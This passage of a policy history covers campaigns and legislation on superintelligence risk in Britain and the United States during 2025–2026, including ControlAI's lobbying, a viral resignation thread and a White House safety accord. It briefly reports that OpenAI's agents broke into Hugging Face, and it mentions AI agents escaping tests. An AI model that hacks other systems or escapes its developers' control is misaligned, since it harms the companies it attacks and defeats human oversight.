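As extinction received less attention at the summits, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, was raising the subject with British parliamentarians. García Martínez (2025) describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* how she and her colleagues began in late 2024, mostly by writing to members they had never met. They asked each one to sign a statement. Staffers and MPs had told them that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but about one in three of the people they met did.

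By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 members of the Westminster and devolved parliaments had signed. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. The number of signatories then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters started introducing their colleagues and the campaign spread with much less effort. Mark Granovetter's threshold model predicts roughly this pattern.

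These figures are a campaigner's own, and the only detailed assessment comes from the group's allies, who declare a conflict of interest. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counts 125 signatories by May 2026 and a success rate of nearly one in two among members who had not already supported the campaign before a meeting. Part of the improvement may be due to friendlier audiences, since supporters are unlikely to introduce colleagues they expect to scoff. In the post's comparison, ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentary supporters a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament, while Zero Hour, a climate group, gained about 45 a year.

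A member could honestly sign the statement without believing that AI was at all likely to cause extinction, so the number of signatures may overstate how many members hold that view. The first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not the member agrees with them. The rest describes superintelligence as a threat to security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the government had already promised.

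García Martínez says she opens with that list of names because listeners who hear only that AI could cause extinction ask how, and she lacks the authority to convince them. When she shows them the 2023 statement, they read the signatures and start to take the subject seriously. The statement therefore helped make it possible to discuss the subject in Parliament, as its organisers had hoped, but some legislators were persuaded by who was worried before they heard the reasons.

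The main obstacle was lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend most of their day on constituents' problems. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met knew only a little about AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Some members felt that a country unable to keep suicide videos off the internet could not hope to control anything more powerful. Another member assumed that a company's board would step in if its AI became too dangerous.

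Present harms sometimes made her work easier. She noticed that sexual deepfakes had led some parliamentarians to question whether existing laws were adequate and to ask for a better understanding of AI. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though it is only one campaigner's impression.

Most of the people she briefed could not change government policy. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. But in March 2026, 11 backbenchers sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

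On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can disable or get round the human authorities responsible. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would also restrict "precursors" to such systems and create criminal offences. Defining superintelligence by its effects avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but a developer may not be able to tell whether a model meets the definition until after building it.

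### September 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread that same evening, American time. It had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, and more than 100 million within days. A view only means that the post appeared on a screen, but few warnings about AI have probably reached so many people so quickly.

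American politicians responded the next day. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, called the thread "highly concerning" on a daytime television show. Bernie Sanders said the public wanted a ban on superintelligence. Two Democrats in the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan, demanded legislation. Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for his bill, which would require developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems.

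Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action within three days. Their leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to spend some of them on a data centre bill. TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı* reports that Trahan and two other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess until Congress had passed meaningful measures on AI.

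The thread also put some people off. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the same politician wanted a special committee on AI so that other committees wouldn't have to learn the subject.

On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination between the leading developers, then international agreement. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis agreed.

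Other executives disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already had strong reasons to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own AI agents without demanding that rivals do the same. Jensen Huang had already called talk of armageddon irresponsible. David Krueger thought Amodei's plan was far too weak and wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

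The American and Chinese governments both dismissed the warnings, though any worldwide slowdown would need their agreement. President Trump blamed "very negative forces", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Guo may have been objecting as much to Amodei's wish to restrict chip exports to China as to Amodei's fears about AI.

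In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to pursue a global treaty. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support.

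### The charge that the alarm was organised

Opponents used the publicity to argue that Coxon's apparent crisis of conscience was really a campaign. David Sacks made this case on a podcast, and *Follow the Power*, a sympathetic newsletter article by Amuse on X, sets out the evidence. The Wall Street Journal published its story about the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. Three people from AI safety organisations shared his thread within 15 minutes, though his account had hardly any history. Two of those organisations had received money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

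If the timings are right, Coxon had spoken to a newspaper beforehand, and people who already campaigned on AI risk quickly spread his message. People who resign on principle often talk to the press first, and campaigners are paid to spread such messages. By the article's own account, no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. Its better point is that Coxon revealed no hidden incident or internal memo, and told a reporter that Anthropic was not yet cutting corners. Journalists sometimes treated his message as a leak, though it was largely a forecast.

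Organised lobbying certainly played a part. ControlAI drafted the British bill, published the parliamentarians' letter and advised on the American ban, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. It did this openly, and the companies and investors who oppose regulation were also organised and had far more money. Legislators have good reason to ask who pays for a campaign, but they need other evidence to judge whether an AI system can escape its developers' control.

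### What had changed by December

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence on 23 September. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that, the day before, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". Neither the American ban nor the British one had become law by early December.

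Trump invited AI company leaders to the White House on 29 September, where Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed an accord with four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to supervise everyone else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

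The accord is evidence that a government can ridicule a warning and still adopt some of the remedies. Signatories, even Huang, promised to monitor whether their models were aligned and to stop them from hacking other systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can enforce the accord, and its four layers cover checks on models but not how fast companies build them.

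On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, at least for now, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Officials who want to warn about superintelligence in the researchers' sense therefore have to use a term that also covers ordinary chatbots. The testing centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should respond to AI's risks and opportunities. Its advice is due within 120 days, in early 2027.

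Some companies did act. OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tightened its research environments before Amodei published his essay. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is a step towards the outside evaluation he proposed, despite the doubts about its independence. There is much less evidence of the coordinated slowdown. At the end of November, Burnham's office said that the most advanced models were improving "much faster than anyone expected".

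Burnham himself had changed position by then. AI was a marginal subject for him when he took office in July. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that his government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control.

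Burnham's main evidence was a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its staff wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter did not predict extinction or give a date, and the officials who wrote it had no product to sell.

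Even so, Burnham did not announce a law to bind AI developers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. Sunak's government had made much the same request at Bletchley three years earlier.

### Was it the warning or the break-ins?

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) seems to give Coxon's thread too much credit for bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate together on one bill. One of them, the Republican leader John Thune, had already spent some time on that legislation by July, as he told Reuters about six weeks before Coxon resigned.

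Several other measures were under way before the thread. In July, six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, and others had introduced the bill Lieu was promoting. Sanders had already announced his ban, and Perrigo (2026) reported on it and Sobel's bill in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* hours before Coxon posted. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products on 9 September, but the legislature had passed it by the time its session ended in late August. OpenAI announced its support for the law at about the same time as Newsom's office announced the signing, too late to affect the outcome.

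The break-ins probably had more influence on what politicians proposed. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* lists it and Anthropic's later disclosures as background to Sobel's bill. Amodei cited the attack as a reason to slow down, and the accord's promise about hacking addresses it almost directly. But ControlAI had drafted its earlier shutdown amendment with Sobel in March, so not every proposal depended on the summer's incidents.

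The thread clearly increased the political reaction. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) notes that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by company staff, and included politicians who rarely spoke about AI. Those earlier warnings had come before anyone could point to agents attacking real companies. The attacks had already alarmed some legislators over the summer, and Coxon then gave journalists a person to write about. Each probably strengthened the other's effect, though one episode can't show how much effect either would have had alone.

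In Britain, a second attack seems to have mattered more than the thread. Burnham turned down the ban in September, at the height of the publicity about extinction. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thought it took that attack and the institute's letter to get him "truly exercised".

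### Which measures would help people now

Some of these measures would reduce present harms even if superintelligence never arrived.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 | Likely effect on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on AI auditors | Signed in September | Useful if auditors also look for faults such as bias |
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | Could reduce hacking and help with weapons, but does not deal with discrimination or surveillance |
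| House bill on security audits | Proposed in July | Could make powerful models harder to misuse |
| British ban on superintelligence | Introduced in September | Little, since existing systems would mostly stay in use |
| American ban on superintelligence | Introduced in September | Little from the ban itself, though the new department might oversee existing systems |
| British cyber security bill | The government promises to pass it | Better protection for health, energy and water services |
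| Manchester Compact | Planned for November 2027 | Could help if developers have to report incidents promptly |

Hacking comes up repeatedly because it belongs to both debates. The British bill would force companies to secure their systems and report attacks within 24 hours, which is useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped from a test. Biased hiring and unfair dismissal by software don't overlap with loss of control in the same way, and the measures that followed September's warnings do very little about them.

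The British bill also has a gap that affects people who are badly off today. It would cover hospitals and power companies, but the government has promised only to review whether to include its own services. Those services include the benefits that the Department for Work and Pensions pays to millions of people.
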